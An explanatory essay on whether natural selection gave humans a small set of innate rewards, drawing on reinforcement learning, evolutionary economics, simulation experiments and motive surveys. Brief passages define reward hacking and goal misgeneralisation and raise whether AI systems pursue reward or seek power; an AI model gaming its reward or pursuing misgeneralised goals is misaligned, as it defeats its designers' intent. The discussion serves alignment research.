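# Evolved human reward functions and what they imply for designing artificial agents

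## Fitness, reward and goals

A reward function is a rule that scores how good or bad an agent's situation is, and the agent learns from the score. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn by trial and error, usually from a reward function chosen by an engineer. Some neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers think that natural selection gave people a reward function too, and that it accounts for much of what people want. If so, humans are an example of how a capable learner develops from the rewards it starts with, and anyone designing rewards for a machine has reason to study them.

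In its strongest form, the claim is that people are born with five rewards: food, safety, sex, status and social legacy, meaning a person's influence on others after death. On this view, each reward has a fairly definite target that a scientist could in principle write down. People come to want nearly everything else, from a particular dish to a career, because experience has tied it to one of the five.

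In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues that all human desires, including compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from an innate reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2021), in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, describes a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as good or bad for the purpose of learning. He counts food, sex and some social interactions as good, and injury and illness as bad. People have to learn to value ice cream, books, sports and specific friendships.

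There is no agreed list of basic human motives. Dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, adopts a 2010 model by the psychologist Douglas Kenrick and colleagues, which ties human motives to reproduction and includes physiological needs, self-protection, affiliation, status and finding a mate. That list has a separate entry for friends and family but none for legacy. Other psychologists have counted anywhere from three basic motives to more than forty. The strong claim could still hold if some of the items were different, but it depends on the set being small, so a list of forty would make it a different theory.

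A learner that adjusts its behaviour according to results must treat some results as good before it has learned anything. Ice cream is too recent for genes to supply a liking for it, but they can supply a liking for sweetness, which experience can extend to ice cream. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay by a neuroscientist in Asterisk, proposes that evolution built many specific cost functions (scores that a learning system adjusts itself to reduce) into the brain, and that these train different parts of the cortex to learn what an animal needs in its niche. The essay endorses Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning subsystem and a "steering" subsystem that trains it.

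### A slice of cake at three levels

A woman is eating a slice of chocolate cake. Selection favoured those of her ancestors who found and ate calories, since they left more surviving descendants. Her brain rewards sweetness, especially when she is hungry. She also wants this cake, which she saw in a bakery window that morning and planned her lunch break around.

These three facts usually apply to the same slice of cake, which makes them easy to confuse, but they don't always hold together. If she drinks a diet cola instead, her brain still rewards the sweetness, though the drink contains almost nothing that would have kept an ancestor alive. If the baker has mistaken salt for sugar, she wants the slice until the first bite, which brings no reward. If a friend explains that the cake won't increase her expected number of grandchildren, she still eats it.

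Selection favours inclusive fitness, which is the success of an organism's genes in later generations, counting its effects on relatives as well as its own offspring. Tooby and Cosmides (1992) explain in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* that relatives count because common ancestry makes them more likely than other members of the species to carry the same inherited feature. A feature that helps kin reproduce therefore also spreads. Inclusive fitness describes what happens to genes over generations, and an organism does not need to represent it in its mind.

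### How and why

In 1961 the Harvard evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished proximate causes, the immediate mechanisms that produce a trait, from ultimate causes, the history that explains why the organism has that trait and not another. He used the example of bird migration. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, give the effect of day length on a hormone in a bird's brain as a typical proximate cause; the selective advantage of migrating is the ultimate one. Mayr thought many heated arguments about "the" cause of something arose because one side was explaining how it happened and the other why. Likewise, two compatible explanations of why someone eats cake are that she likes sweet things and that selection favored this liking because sugar provided calories.

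Two years later the ethologist Niko Tinbergen proposed a finer division into four questions about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what it does for survival and reproduction, and how it evolved from earlier forms. The question about development is important here because a liking for sweetness may need little experience, but the woman acquired her liking for this bakery's chocolate cake.

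Laland and colleagues think Mayr's scheme suits migration because the seasons do not change in response to the birds. In other cases, causes act in both directions. A peahen's preference for showy tails is a proximate mechanism in her and also the selection pressure behind the peacock's tail, so the tail and the preference evolve together. This happens even with food. By planting crops and processing food, people created selection for gene variants that help digest starch. We can still distinguish how a behavior works from why it evolved, but we can't assume that a fixed environment shaped the rewards of passive brains. That assumption is probably least accurate for social rewards, where the environment consisted largely of other people with evolved rewards of their own.

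### Executing adaptations

Some researchers have linked these levels by proposing, roughly, that people unconsciously try to maximise their fitness. *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, by the anthropologist Donald Symons (1990), quotes Robin Dunbar's suggestion that the variety of social behaviour within a species comes from applying a single underlying rule, such as maximising the number of offspring reared to maturity, in different circumstances.

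Tooby and Cosmides reject the idea, arguing that organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is an inherited feature that selection built because it solved some problem in the past. Over many generations, selection shaped a set of mechanisms that now produce a person's behaviour in response to her situation. Selection does not adjust what she does on any particular occasion. Some evolved mechanisms probably do work by pursuing goals, but these are goals such as "stay warm" or "protect your infant".

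This changes the question a researcher asks about, for example, a woman salting her eggs. Someone who thinks people maximise fitness would ask how the salt increases her fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism for salt preference humans have, if any, and how it suited the body's need for salt and the availability of salt in the Pleistocene, the period up to about 12,000 years ago when much of human evolution took place.

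Symons goes further, arguing that Dunbar's deep rule could not exist. A brain that ran on "maximise offspring" would be like a chess program whose only rule is "win", which defines success but gives no way to choose a move. For Symons, calling something an adaptation is a claim about the past, so the human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it benefits anyone now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay on the site Read the Sequences, makes the same point about taste buds. They suit a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, but modern people live among cheap chocolate and advertisements.

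As evidence that people do not maximise fitness, Symons points out that most people in industrial societies consciously choose to have far fewer children than they could. This is suggestive but not decisive, since a few well-provided children might leave more descendants than many poor ones. Symons is impatient with such replies, which he regards as a search for hidden benefits. His case of the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, is harder to explain in that way. Tobacco and cannabis had reached them only recently, yet about half the men and a third of the women smoked, which visibly harmed their health. The anthropologist Robert Bailey knew Efe who would walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk back the same day for a supply that lasted twelve hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, although wealth was associated with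 getting wives among Efe men. A mechanism that calculated fitness would have stopped them smoking, so their behaviour is more consistent with a mechanism that responds to certain chemical effects in the brain, whatever their source.

Adaptation-execution also means that we can't infer a secret motive from a desire's evolutionary function. The woman in the bakery wants cake, and the evolutionary explanation for that desire doesn't show that she secretly wants calories or grandchildren. *Response to Buller*, part of an exchange over whether evolutionary explanations uncover hidden motives, argues that evolutionary psychology should not replace the everyday picture of motivation with one based on hidden motives. People may have motives they are unaware of, but showing this requires evidence about their minds, which an account of selection does not provide.

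### Reward and value

Reinforcement learning supplies the exact terms for the two lower levels. In the standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent and its environment interact in steps. At step *t* the agent is in a state Sₜ (whatever information it has about its situation) and takes an action Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state. The agent should choose actions that make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

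Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0, only the next reward matters, and as γ approaches 1, the agent gives more weight to later rewards.

The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there onwards, given how it behaves. Suppose that walking to the bakery brings a reward of −1, queuing brings another −1, and eating the cake brings 10, with γ at 0.9. Sitting at a table with the slice is then worth 10, standing in the queue is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and being at her desk, about to set out, is worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. The desk has a high value because of what follows, even though the next reward is negative. An agent with γ at 0 would stay at the desk because it would count only that next reward.

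In each line of that calculation, the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Sutton and Barto call this the Bellman equation, and it suggests how a learner can estimate values it doesn't know in advance. Suppose the woman has never tried this cake and expects a reward of only 4. She eats it and gets 10, so her estimate for sitting down with a slice goes up. On later visits, the higher estimate raises her estimate for the queue, and then for the desk. Eventually she finds the thought of the bakery attractive at eleven in the morning, although her reward function contains nothing about bakeries. This is the mechanism behind the second half of the strong claim, that people learn most of their wants from a few inborn rewards.

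Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, since without rewards there would be nothing to predict. But values guide choice, and they are much harder to get right because an agent has to keep re-estimating them over its whole life. Learned values also influence later learning. In the Bellman equation, they appear alongside rewards, and a rise in either raises the estimated value of the preceding state. Butlin therefore includes the word "innate" in his definition of a reward function.

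It can be hard to tell from outside whether experience has changed a person's values or her rewards. *Value Internalization* (2024), a paper on how agents might acquire values from social reward, argues that experience changes rewards. Cultures differ greatly in what their members find rewarding, such as spicy food, and the paper infers that learning must have a substantial role in determining what is rewarding. Someone who thinks experience changes only values would answer that chilli-eaters have the same inborn rewards as everyone else and have learned to value chilli. The two explanations make different predictions, at least in principle. A learned value should fade once chilli no longer leads to inborn rewards such as company or approval, whereas a new reward should last even then.

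Two conventions in Sutton and Barto's textbook need care when the agent is a person. They count the reward computation as part of the environment, even when it happens inside the agent's body, because the agent cannot change it at will. The woman, for example, cannot decide that sugar will taste bitter. Since this boundary is based only on what she can control, the theory doesn't specify how much she knows about her own rewards. Sutton and Barto also use "goal" to mean maximising reward. Here, a goal is an outcome that an agent represents and plans towards, whether or not it leads to reward or fitness. The woman's goal is the cake, and she may never have thought about reward.

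### What the claim leaves to settle

Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, because it might learn to take pieces even if it loses the game. That would be reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. Goal misgeneralisation means learning a goal that matches the reward in training but not in new situations, as when a robot trained only in mazes with green exits learns to seek green things.

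Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning. Selection seems to have done the opposite with people and rewarded the equivalent of taking pieces. One open question is why it rewarded food and sex rather than offspring. Others are whether the brain contains anything that deserves to be called a reward function, and how exact its targets would have to be for the strong claim to hold. A tongue can detect sweetness, but it is much less obvious what a brain would have to detect in order to reward status, or whether status is one thing. People could learn from a reward for legacy only if it reached them before they died. It is also unclear whether people can tell by introspection which of their wants are inborn.

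Human evolution also raises questions about AI design. If selection "trained" people for fitness but produced people who love cake, should engineers expect a similar gap between what they reward and what their systems pursue? Do today's AI models learn to want reward, the things that accompanied it in training, or neither? In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes takes human social instincts as apparent proof that some reward functions produce agents that don't ruthlessly seek power. Could anyone write down such a function and give it to a machine? And should an AI system serving the woman in the bakery attend to what her brain rewards or to what she wants?

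## Why selection would reward food and sex rather than offspring

Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet people like food for its own sake. If their only reward were for having descendants, which looks like the obvious design, a woman would eat only because she had worked out that starving people raise few children. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) also cite the demographic transition, in which incomes rose and birth rates fell, as evidence that people give up possible children for other things they want.

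Several economists have tried to explain this, framing the puzzle in terms of utility functions, which score outcomes by how much a person wants them. A utility function isn't quite a reward function, since a person uses it to choose between options and need not learn from it. But in these models, the things people want for their own sake play much the same role as primary rewards in reinforcement learning.

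### Too few children to learn from

Children are a poor teaching signal because each person has so few of them. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, imagines an individual facing a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers whose payouts are unknown at the start. No ancestor has met this machine, so an inherited instruction to pull the left lever would be useless. Each pull yields some rate of food consumption, which in turn yields children at a certain rate. Robson shows that a simple rule of thumb can maximize the expected number of children over many pulls if the individual has an inborn utility function that converts consumption into expected offspring. In a companion paper, *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), he adds that the rule needs no beliefs about probabilities, and that any other rule that succeeds with every possible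 pair of levers must behave as if it contained the same utility function.

An individual could instead learn which option is better by counting the children that follow each one, but she may then choose the worse option. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) gives an example. Option A brings two children with probability 2/3 and one child with probability 1/3, while option B has those probabilities reversed. Someone who doesn't know this tries each option once, commits to the one that gave more children, and tosses a coin if they tie. A gives more children 4/9 of the time and the two tie 4/9 of the time, so she chooses A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3. A third of people like her therefore settle on B, a mistake that people born preferring A avoid.

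Those born preferring A have an average of 5/3 children each, while the experimenters average 14/9 once they have committed. The difference is only about 7% per generation, but it compounds. If the two types started equally common, those born preferring A would outnumber the experimenters by about a thousand to one after 100 generations.

Robson compares an inborn utility function to the scoring system of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Deep Blue could not search from the opening to checkmate, so it looked a limited number of moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by the pieces left and the state of the board. Robson suggests thinking of each piece's score as a statistical estimate, from many complete games, of how much that piece adds to the chance of winning. A liking for food would then summarise how much food added to reproduction over many complete lives.

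In Sutton and Barto's terms, a score for food or sex is closer to a value than to a reward, because it predicts later offspring. Individuals inherit this score rather than learn it, and it works as a fixed reward throughout their lives. But on the timescale of selection it is an estimate, which can become inaccurate when the environment changes.

Scores also require less inherited information than instructions. Robson points out that an animal choosing between pairs of options could in principle inherit the right answer for each pair. With 100 foods, it would need 4,950 answers, whereas it could make the same choices with 100 scores, one for each food.

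### Two kinds of knowledge

The argument so far allows for a woman who wants only children, is born knowing that food helps people have them, and eats for that reason. To explain why people aren't like that, the economists borrow a model of delegation called the principal–agent problem. The owner of a firm (the principal) knows less about its daily business than the manager (the agent), so the owner designs a contract that makes it in the manager's interest to decide well. In the biological version, which Robson credits to Ken Binmore, nature is the principal, the individual is the agent, and a utility function takes the place of the contract. Nature's role here is a metaphor for a long process in which people with certain inherited preferences left more descendants than others did.

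Robson and Robalino consider a forager who chooses which foods to look for and where. The effect of a balanced diet on reproduction stays much the same over many generations, and the ancestral record contains far more evidence about it than she could gather herself. Where the berries are this week is too local and short-lived for selection to act on. If the best places to look had also stayed the same, selection could have fixed her behaviour entirely. Since they change, she does best if selection gives her a utility function that weighs foods by their effect on reproduction and leaves her to work out where to find them.

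Rayo and Robson compare this arrangement with two others that would, in theory, work just as well. People born with all the information in the ancestral record could want only offspring and still choose correctly. Alternatively, people could have a utility function that rewarded the single best action in every local circumstance. They would then be automatons with no reason to draw inferences about anything. Neither is much like a human being. For example, no woman is born knowing that her children will benefit if her partner's immune system is compatible with her own, but there is some evidence that women prefer the smell of compatible partners.

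Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, argue that selection supplies preferences rather than knowledge because mutation can adjust preferences much more easily than beliefs. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour whichever group does better, however complicated the chemistry that makes carrots useful. For people to be born understanding vitamin A and its effects on the body, mutations would have to search a vastly larger space of possible brains.

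People couldn't reliably learn the reproductive value of sex from experience. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a successful birth, and the chance varies with the partner's health and age. Someone learning by trial and error would see about one success in fifty attempts, and only after a nine-month delay. Samuelson and Swinkels infer from people's enjoyment of sex that our ancestors were better at working out how to get it than at calculating its benefits.

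Their central result is that a person who fully understood the causes and statistics of her world would leave more descendants if she valued only descendants, because a separate taste for food or sex could only distort her choices. On this account, inborn rewards like these become useful when her understanding has gaps, because they compensate for what she doesn't know.

### How strong a liking should be

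Rayo and Robson find that the inborn reward for a good depends both on how much the good contributed to fitness and on how ignorant the individual is of its value.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a forager is deciding how much effort to spend on a certain food, and that the ideal effort equals the food's true worth. Her own evidence puts its worth at 1, with a precision of 1. (Precision is one divided by the variance, so a higher figure means less uncertainty.) The ancestral record puts it at 5, with a precision of 9. The best estimate weights each figure by its precision:

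(9 × 5 + 1 × 1) / 10 = 4.6

If she cared only about offspring and relied on her own evidence, she would choose an effort of 1. An inborn liking can supply the missing information without her ever knowing the reason for it. Rayo and Robson's formula for this case gives her the utility function

U = y − 9(x − 5)²

where x is her effort and y is her fitness, which falls with the square of the distance between her effort and the ideal. The second term is the inborn part. It makes an effort close to 5 attractive in itself, and its weight of 9 is the ratio of the two precisions. When she maximises U using only her own evidence, she chooses 4.6.

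Now suppose her own evidence also has a precision of 9. The best estimate drops to 3, and the weight on the inborn part falls from 9 to 1. With a precision of 81, the estimate is 1.4 and the weight is 1/9. The ancestral record about the food is the same in all three cases, but the better her own information, the less she needs the inborn push.

Samuelson and Swinkels add that the size of the reward should depend on the mistakes people make when they are nearly undecided, since those are the only cases in which a small reward can change what they do. In one of their examples, a person knows her exact chance of surviving to reproduce if she eats something. If she abstains, her true chance is 1/3, but her impression of it is a random number between 0 and 1, which she treats as accurate. On average she overrates abstaining by 1/6. However, on a scale where surviving to reproduce is worth 1, the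 best inborn bonus for eating is 1/3, twice her average error. With that bonus, eating and abstaining are equally good on average in the cases where she can't decide.

They use similar reasoning to explain why many people fear snakes and few fear mushrooms. Suppose that a snake-infested swamp kills one visitor in 1,000 and gives the rest no warning, while a poisonous mushroom kills two eaters in 1,000 and makes the others ill. The mushroom is deadlier, but someone who wrongly thinks it is safe will probably get sick and stop eating it, whereas someone who makes the same mistake about the swamp will keep crossing it until a snake bites her. An inborn fear of snakes is therefore more useful than an inborn fear of mushrooms. Rayo and Robson make a similar point about hikers on Baffin Island, who worry more about polar bears than about rivers even though rivers are more dangerous overall. Hikers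 often have good reasons to cross a river, so it is better to leave that decision to them, but they hardly ever have a good reason to approach a bear.

These stories are plausible, but the economists started from familiar fears and worked backward to an explanation. Testing the theory properly would require an independent measure of how much ancestral people knew about snakes, mushrooms, bears and rivers, which would be very hard to get.

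If the theory is right, some rewards for food should depend on more than what is eaten. Samuelson and Swinkels think that our ancestors were better at judging whether a hunt was worth the risk than whether it was safe to skip a meal, since a famine could follow years of plenty. A strong liking for steak would lead people into dangerous hunts, and a weak one would let them pass up meat that was already cooked. Samuelson and Swinkels propose as a solution a moderate liking combined with displeasure at leaving a steak uneaten when it is in plain view. A salad would then be less rewarding if there was a steak on the next table.

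### Searching for the best reward

The people in these models already know how to act on their preferences. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, consider agents that have to learn. They define an *optimal reward function* as the one that yields the highest expected fitness for a given learner and a given range of environments:

r* = arg max E[F(h)]

The maximum is over all the reward functions r that the learner could have. Here h is the history of a whole life spent learning from r in an environment drawn at random from the range, F(h) is that life's fitness score, and E is the average. The learner works only to increase r and never sees F. One candidate for r is fitness itself, for example a reward of 1 for each child and 0 for everything else. By definition, the optimal reward function does at least as well as this one, but it may do no better.

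Singh and colleagues built a simulated world called Hungry-Thirsty, a 6 × 6 grid with walls that divide it into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the corners vary between environments. The agent gains a point of fitness for each step on which it isn't hungry. Hunger returns one step after a meal, so each meal earns one point. Drinking earns no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent had 75,000 steps to learn using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates from experience how much reward each action will eventually bring.

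The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger (hungry or fed) and thirst (thirsty or not). Many of these produced more eating than any fitness-based function, which distinguished only between hungry and fed. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, with large positive rewards for the rare moments of being fed. A hungry agent was thus penalised 0.04 for also being thirsty, although water doesn't directly contribute to fitness. All the functions that beat the fitness-based ones penalised thirst, but the penalty had to be about the right size. When relief from thirst was too rewarding, the agent didn't eat often enough.

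The reward function encoded the fact that water helps, which was true in every environment, and the agent had to learn where the water was. The economists' models divide the problem in the same way, except that the individual there is limited by a mistaken belief and here by a short life. Singh, Lewis and colleagues note in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that a simple reward for fitness would be sufficient if the agent had enough time in an unchanging world and a learning method guaranteed to find the best behaviour.

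Genetic programming, which evolves computer programs over many generations, is closer to evolution than trying thousands of reward functions one by one. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) used it to search for rewards in the same world. With the agent's hunger and thirst as inputs, it evolved a reward function that beat the best one from the earlier search, partly because it wasn't restricted to a preset list of numbers. Adding the agent's position led to a slightly better function, though the larger search lagged behind for about ten generations. Adding two or four irrelevant random numbers slowed progress only a little. So variation and selection can discover which features are worth rewarding, at least when a programmer has already supplied "hungry" and "thirsty" as inputs, which an animal's body has to compute.

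Another experiment by Singh, Lewis and colleagues shows how much the best reward function can depend on the learner. The agent, a simulated bird, lives in three short corridors with a worm at the end of one of them. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor, which the bird can't see until it gets there. The bird plans as if its current observation told it everything relevant, so it keeps expecting worms where it has found them before. Over 10,000 steps, birds rewarded only for eating ate 1.09 worms on average, because most of them got stuck. Birds that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward function combined a small weight on eating with a much larger weight on doing things the bird had not done recently, and birds with this reward function ate 408.7 worms. A bird with a better memory might not have needed the reward for novelty.

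Real animals seem to have something similar. Singh, Lewis and colleagues review older experiments in which hungry rats sometimes explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and crossed electrified grids to reach them. Monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Exploring kept its appeal even when no primary reward followed, whereas a learned value would have faded. This counts against an older explanation from some psychologists, that animals learn to value exploring because it leads to food or safety. Children also begin to explore too soon after birth to have learned that it leads to rewards.

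This is fairly good evidence that curiosity is a primary reward, although it doesn't appear in the list of food, safety, sex, status and legacy. One could add it as a sixth item, but these models don't determine where the list should end. A reward is worth having wherever a common feature of ancestral life mattered for fitness and individuals were bad at discovering that for themselves. Rayo and Robson mention that Jeremy Bentham counted 26 kinds of simple pleasure and pain, though they doubt that all of them were primary.

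Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning. Singh, Lewis and colleagues still consider this a sensible warning to engineers who would otherwise guess at helpful rewards by hand. The reward functions in their experiments worked because an extensive search scored each candidate by agents' fitness over their whole lives, and natural selection has carried out a similar search on a far larger scale.

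### Rewards that evolve through births and deaths

In all these experiments, a researcher chose a fitness score and kept the reward functions that scored highest. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) used no such score. Its simulation begins with 50 circular agents in a walled arena where food keeps reappearing. Agents gain energy by eating and lose it by living and moving. Those with more energy are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die, though even those with plenty of energy eventually die of old age. Each agent starts life with a random neural network and must learn how to behave. It inherits only some of its parent's energy and, with small mutations, two numbers that set how much reward it gets from food and from moving.

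Both weights started close to zero and could range from −10 to 10. Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times for about ten million steps each, or 300 to 400 generations. By the end, births and deaths had made almost all the food weights positive, and most were above 4, although no one had specified that food was good.

The weight for movement was less consistent. Since moving uses energy, Kanagawa and Doya expected it to become slightly unpleasant. It did in three runs, but in the other two it became strongly rewarding. They suspect that finding movement rewarding helps newborn agents, which haven't yet learned from eating, although it wastes the energy of experienced ones. If they are right, two populations in the same environment can evolve opposite rewards that both work well enough to persist. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring a species' rewards from the problems its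 ancestors faced.

Scarcity also mattered. In a smaller arena with the same supply of food, agents ate about four and a half times as much per step, and their liking for food rarely became strong. When all the food appeared around the centre, almost nothing evolved. A reward for food helps little if an agent would bump into enough food anyway. Rewards for less nutritious food were also less stable than rewards for normal food.

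Engineers can give artificial agents a single reward for the survival of their genes, which people lack. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes, among other rewards, one that gives an agent a point for every related genotype alive, weighted by how closely that genotype matches its own. The agent has to discover for itself how to keep its genes going. A simulation can calculate this reward because it has access to every living agent's genes at every step. Human foragers had no such access, and the signals they did have, such as a sweet taste or a full stomach, were only correlated with the survival of their genes.

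### What the models leave out

Rayo and Robson assume that nature chooses the best utility function, as a stand-in for the result of a long trial-and-error process, rather than modelling evolution itself. They allow that the arrangement people ended up with may be a harmless accident of history, since others would have worked equally well in theory. Their argument shows that an inborn liking for food would be a good solution to a problem our ancestors probably had, but not that it arose for that reason. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's scenarios leave out several relevant ideas from other work on evolution, and that accounting for them leads to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

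The models also do better at explaining why people value food than why they wouldn't value offspring. The forager's utility function above still includes y, so she wants offspring as well as wanting to spend effort on the food. Robson's point about small numbers is an argument against learning from births, but a person could still want children without using them as a teaching signal. Many people do want children, and Samuelson and Swinkels's argument about ignorance seems the most helpful for explaining why this want doesn't determine all the others.

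These models mostly leave out other people. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that a person's success doesn't depend on how common her type is, which is reasonable for digesting food but not for competing for mates. The economic models generally count a person's own offspring and leave out the other relatives who matter for inclusive fitness. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) partly fills this gap by simulating predators and prey that inherit reward weights for what they sense as well as for what they eat, but its world is still far simpler than one with reputations, alliances and inherited wealth. The models therefore support inborn rewards for food and sex much more strongly than for status or legacy.

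Rayo and Robson say that their mechanism would have produced the best choices among hunter-gatherers but may no longer do so. They single out contraception, which lets people have sex without having children but leaves sex just as rewarding.

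## What "well specified" means, and whether brains meet the standard

The economists' models show why inborn rewards would have been useful to our ancestors, but not what the brain contains. The strong claim requires that a scientist could in principle write down the target of each reward. An engineer can do this for chess in one line (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for anything else), but nobody has written such a line for status.

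Calling human rewards "well specified" can mean that people everywhere share the same motives, that genes build the circuits that compute each reward, with little influence from upbringing, or that the rewards combine into a single score, as they do in Sutton and Barto's textbook. Any one of these could be true without the others. Almost everyone wants money, for example, but no gene specifies money as a reward. And the brain could have exact circuits for hunger and fear without ever adding their outputs together.

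### Lists of motives

In the mid-twentieth century, most psychologists recognised only a few primary drives, such as hunger and thirst. They thought people learned to want everything else by association. A baby, for example, came to want its mother because she was always there at feeding time. The strong claim has the same structure, with a slightly longer list of primary drives.

The psychologist Harry Harlow tested this theory on rhesus monkeys that he raised in isolation with two artificial mothers, one made of wire and one soft. The monkeys preferred the soft mother even when all their food came from the wire one. If their desire for contact had been a learned value based on food, they should have preferred the wire mother.

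Harlow's student Abraham Maslow proposed in 1943 that people have several independent kinds of need. He arranged them in an order that textbooks now draw as a pyramid, with physiological needs at the bottom, then safety, affection and esteem, and "self-actualization" (fulfilling one's creative potential) at the top. *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs* (Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues, 2010) kept the lower levels but replaced the top one with three reproductive goals: finding a mate, keeping a mate and being a parent.

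The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp took a different approach. By electrically stimulating deep regions of animals' brains and watching what the animals did, he identified seven emotional systems, whose names he wrote in capitals. They overlap only partly with the other lists:

| Motive | Five-item list | Revised pyramid | Panksepp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and other bodily needs | Food | Physiological needs | Treated separately from the seven |
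| Safety | Safety | Self-protection | FEAR |
| Sex | Sex | Finding a mate | LUST |
| Status | Status | Status | None |
| Influence after death | Legacy | None | None |
| Caring for family | None | Parenting | CARE |
| Friendship and company | None | Affiliation | PANIC (distress at separation), PLAY |
| Curiosity | None | None | SEEKING |

Panksepp's seventh system, RAGE, has no counterpart in the other columns, and neither does keeping a mate.

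The most surprising omission from the five-item list is care for relatives, since relatives count directly toward inclusive fitness. Legacy, which appears on no other list, might cover children, but it doesn't cover a woman driving her brother to hospital, because she isn't trying to influence the world after her death. The list also omits friendship, and it omits curiosity despite the experiments on rats and monkeys.

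The lists also describe different things. Kenrick and colleagues removed self-actualization because they doubted it had an evolutionary function of its own. They think a musician's devotion to music mostly served status and mating. A commentary in the same journal, *What Happened to Self-Actualization?* (2010), calls the removal premature. Kenrick and colleagues' argument is about what selection favoured, so even if they are right, the musician's brain might still reward playing well for its own sake. Panksepp's list is closer to a list of rewards because it comes from stimulating brains, though mostly those of other mammals.

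### What people say they want

Psychologists have used a questionnaire called the Fundamental Social Motives Inventory to check how widely people share the motives on Kenrick's list. The questionnaire has six statements for each of 11 motives, and people rate each statement on a seven-point scale. One statement about status is "I want to be in a position of leadership."

Ko, Pick and colleagues (2020), in *Family Matters*, surveyed 7,296 people in 27 countries. In every country, people rated caring for family and keeping a partner above finding a new partner. After a 2021 correction to the Spanish data, the average gap between caring for family and finding a partner was 1.62 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. Men rated finding a partner higher than women did, but only by 0.24 standard deviations. Even single people rated caring for family above finding a partner, by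 about one standard deviation.

In *Family still matters*, Pick, Ko and colleagues (2022) extended the survey to 15,915 people in 42 countries, some surveyed before the COVID-19 pandemic and others during its first year. In the 19 countries with data from both periods, parents rated caring for their children 5.44 on average before the pandemic. Status averaged 4.63, protecting oneself from dangerous people 4.57, avoiding disease 4.04 and finding a partner 3.36. During the pandemic, avoiding disease rose to 4.70, by far the largest change. Caring for children rose to 5.75, while status fell to 4.53 and finding a partner to 3.17.

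The similarity between countries is impressive, but most of the respondents were young, and in many countries they came from a single community or were undergraduates. The questionnaire also has no statements about food, curiosity or legacy, so it can't show whether those belong on the list. Some of the gaps could be due to wording, since it is easier to agree that you like spending time with your children than that you want to be a leader. Ko and colleagues partly address this with a separate study in which 3,214 adults ranked short descriptions of ten goals, and finding a partner was most often ranked last. However, those adults averaged 47 years old and came from a group interested in life coaching.

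A bigger problem is that the questionnaire measures what people consider important, which may differ from what their brains reward. In another study that Ko and colleagues describe, 565 people said what they would do to pursue meaning in life and what they would do to pursue pleasure. Caring for family was much more relevant to pursuing meaning than finding a partner was, but the two were about equally relevant to pursuing pleasure. Ko and colleagues accept that people can report what preoccupies them day to day but probably not the ultimate reason for it.

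Shared motives might also come from shared circumstances. Every human infant depends on adults for years, so people in all 42 countries could learn to value their families even without an inborn reward. Harlow's monkey experiments are better evidence than questionnaires on whether a motive is inborn, because he could control what the monkeys had experienced.

### Dopamine and surprise

To find out whether genes build the circuits that compute rewards, one has to look at the brain. The obvious place to start is dopamine, a chemical messenger that popular writing often equates with reward. In the standard theory, dopamine signals something slightly different, the *reward prediction error*, which measures how much better or worse things turn out than the animal expected:

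δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

Here V(S) is the animal's current estimate of the value of a state, and the other symbols mean the same as in Sutton and Barto's textbook. No further reward follows the cake, so when the woman in the bakery expected 4 from it and got 10, the error was 6. Once her estimate reaches 10, eating the cake produces no error.

On her next visit, the surprise comes earlier. She had valued standing in the queue at −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6. Queuing still gives her a reward of −1, but it now leads to a slice that she values at 10, so the error is −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 2.6 = 5.4.

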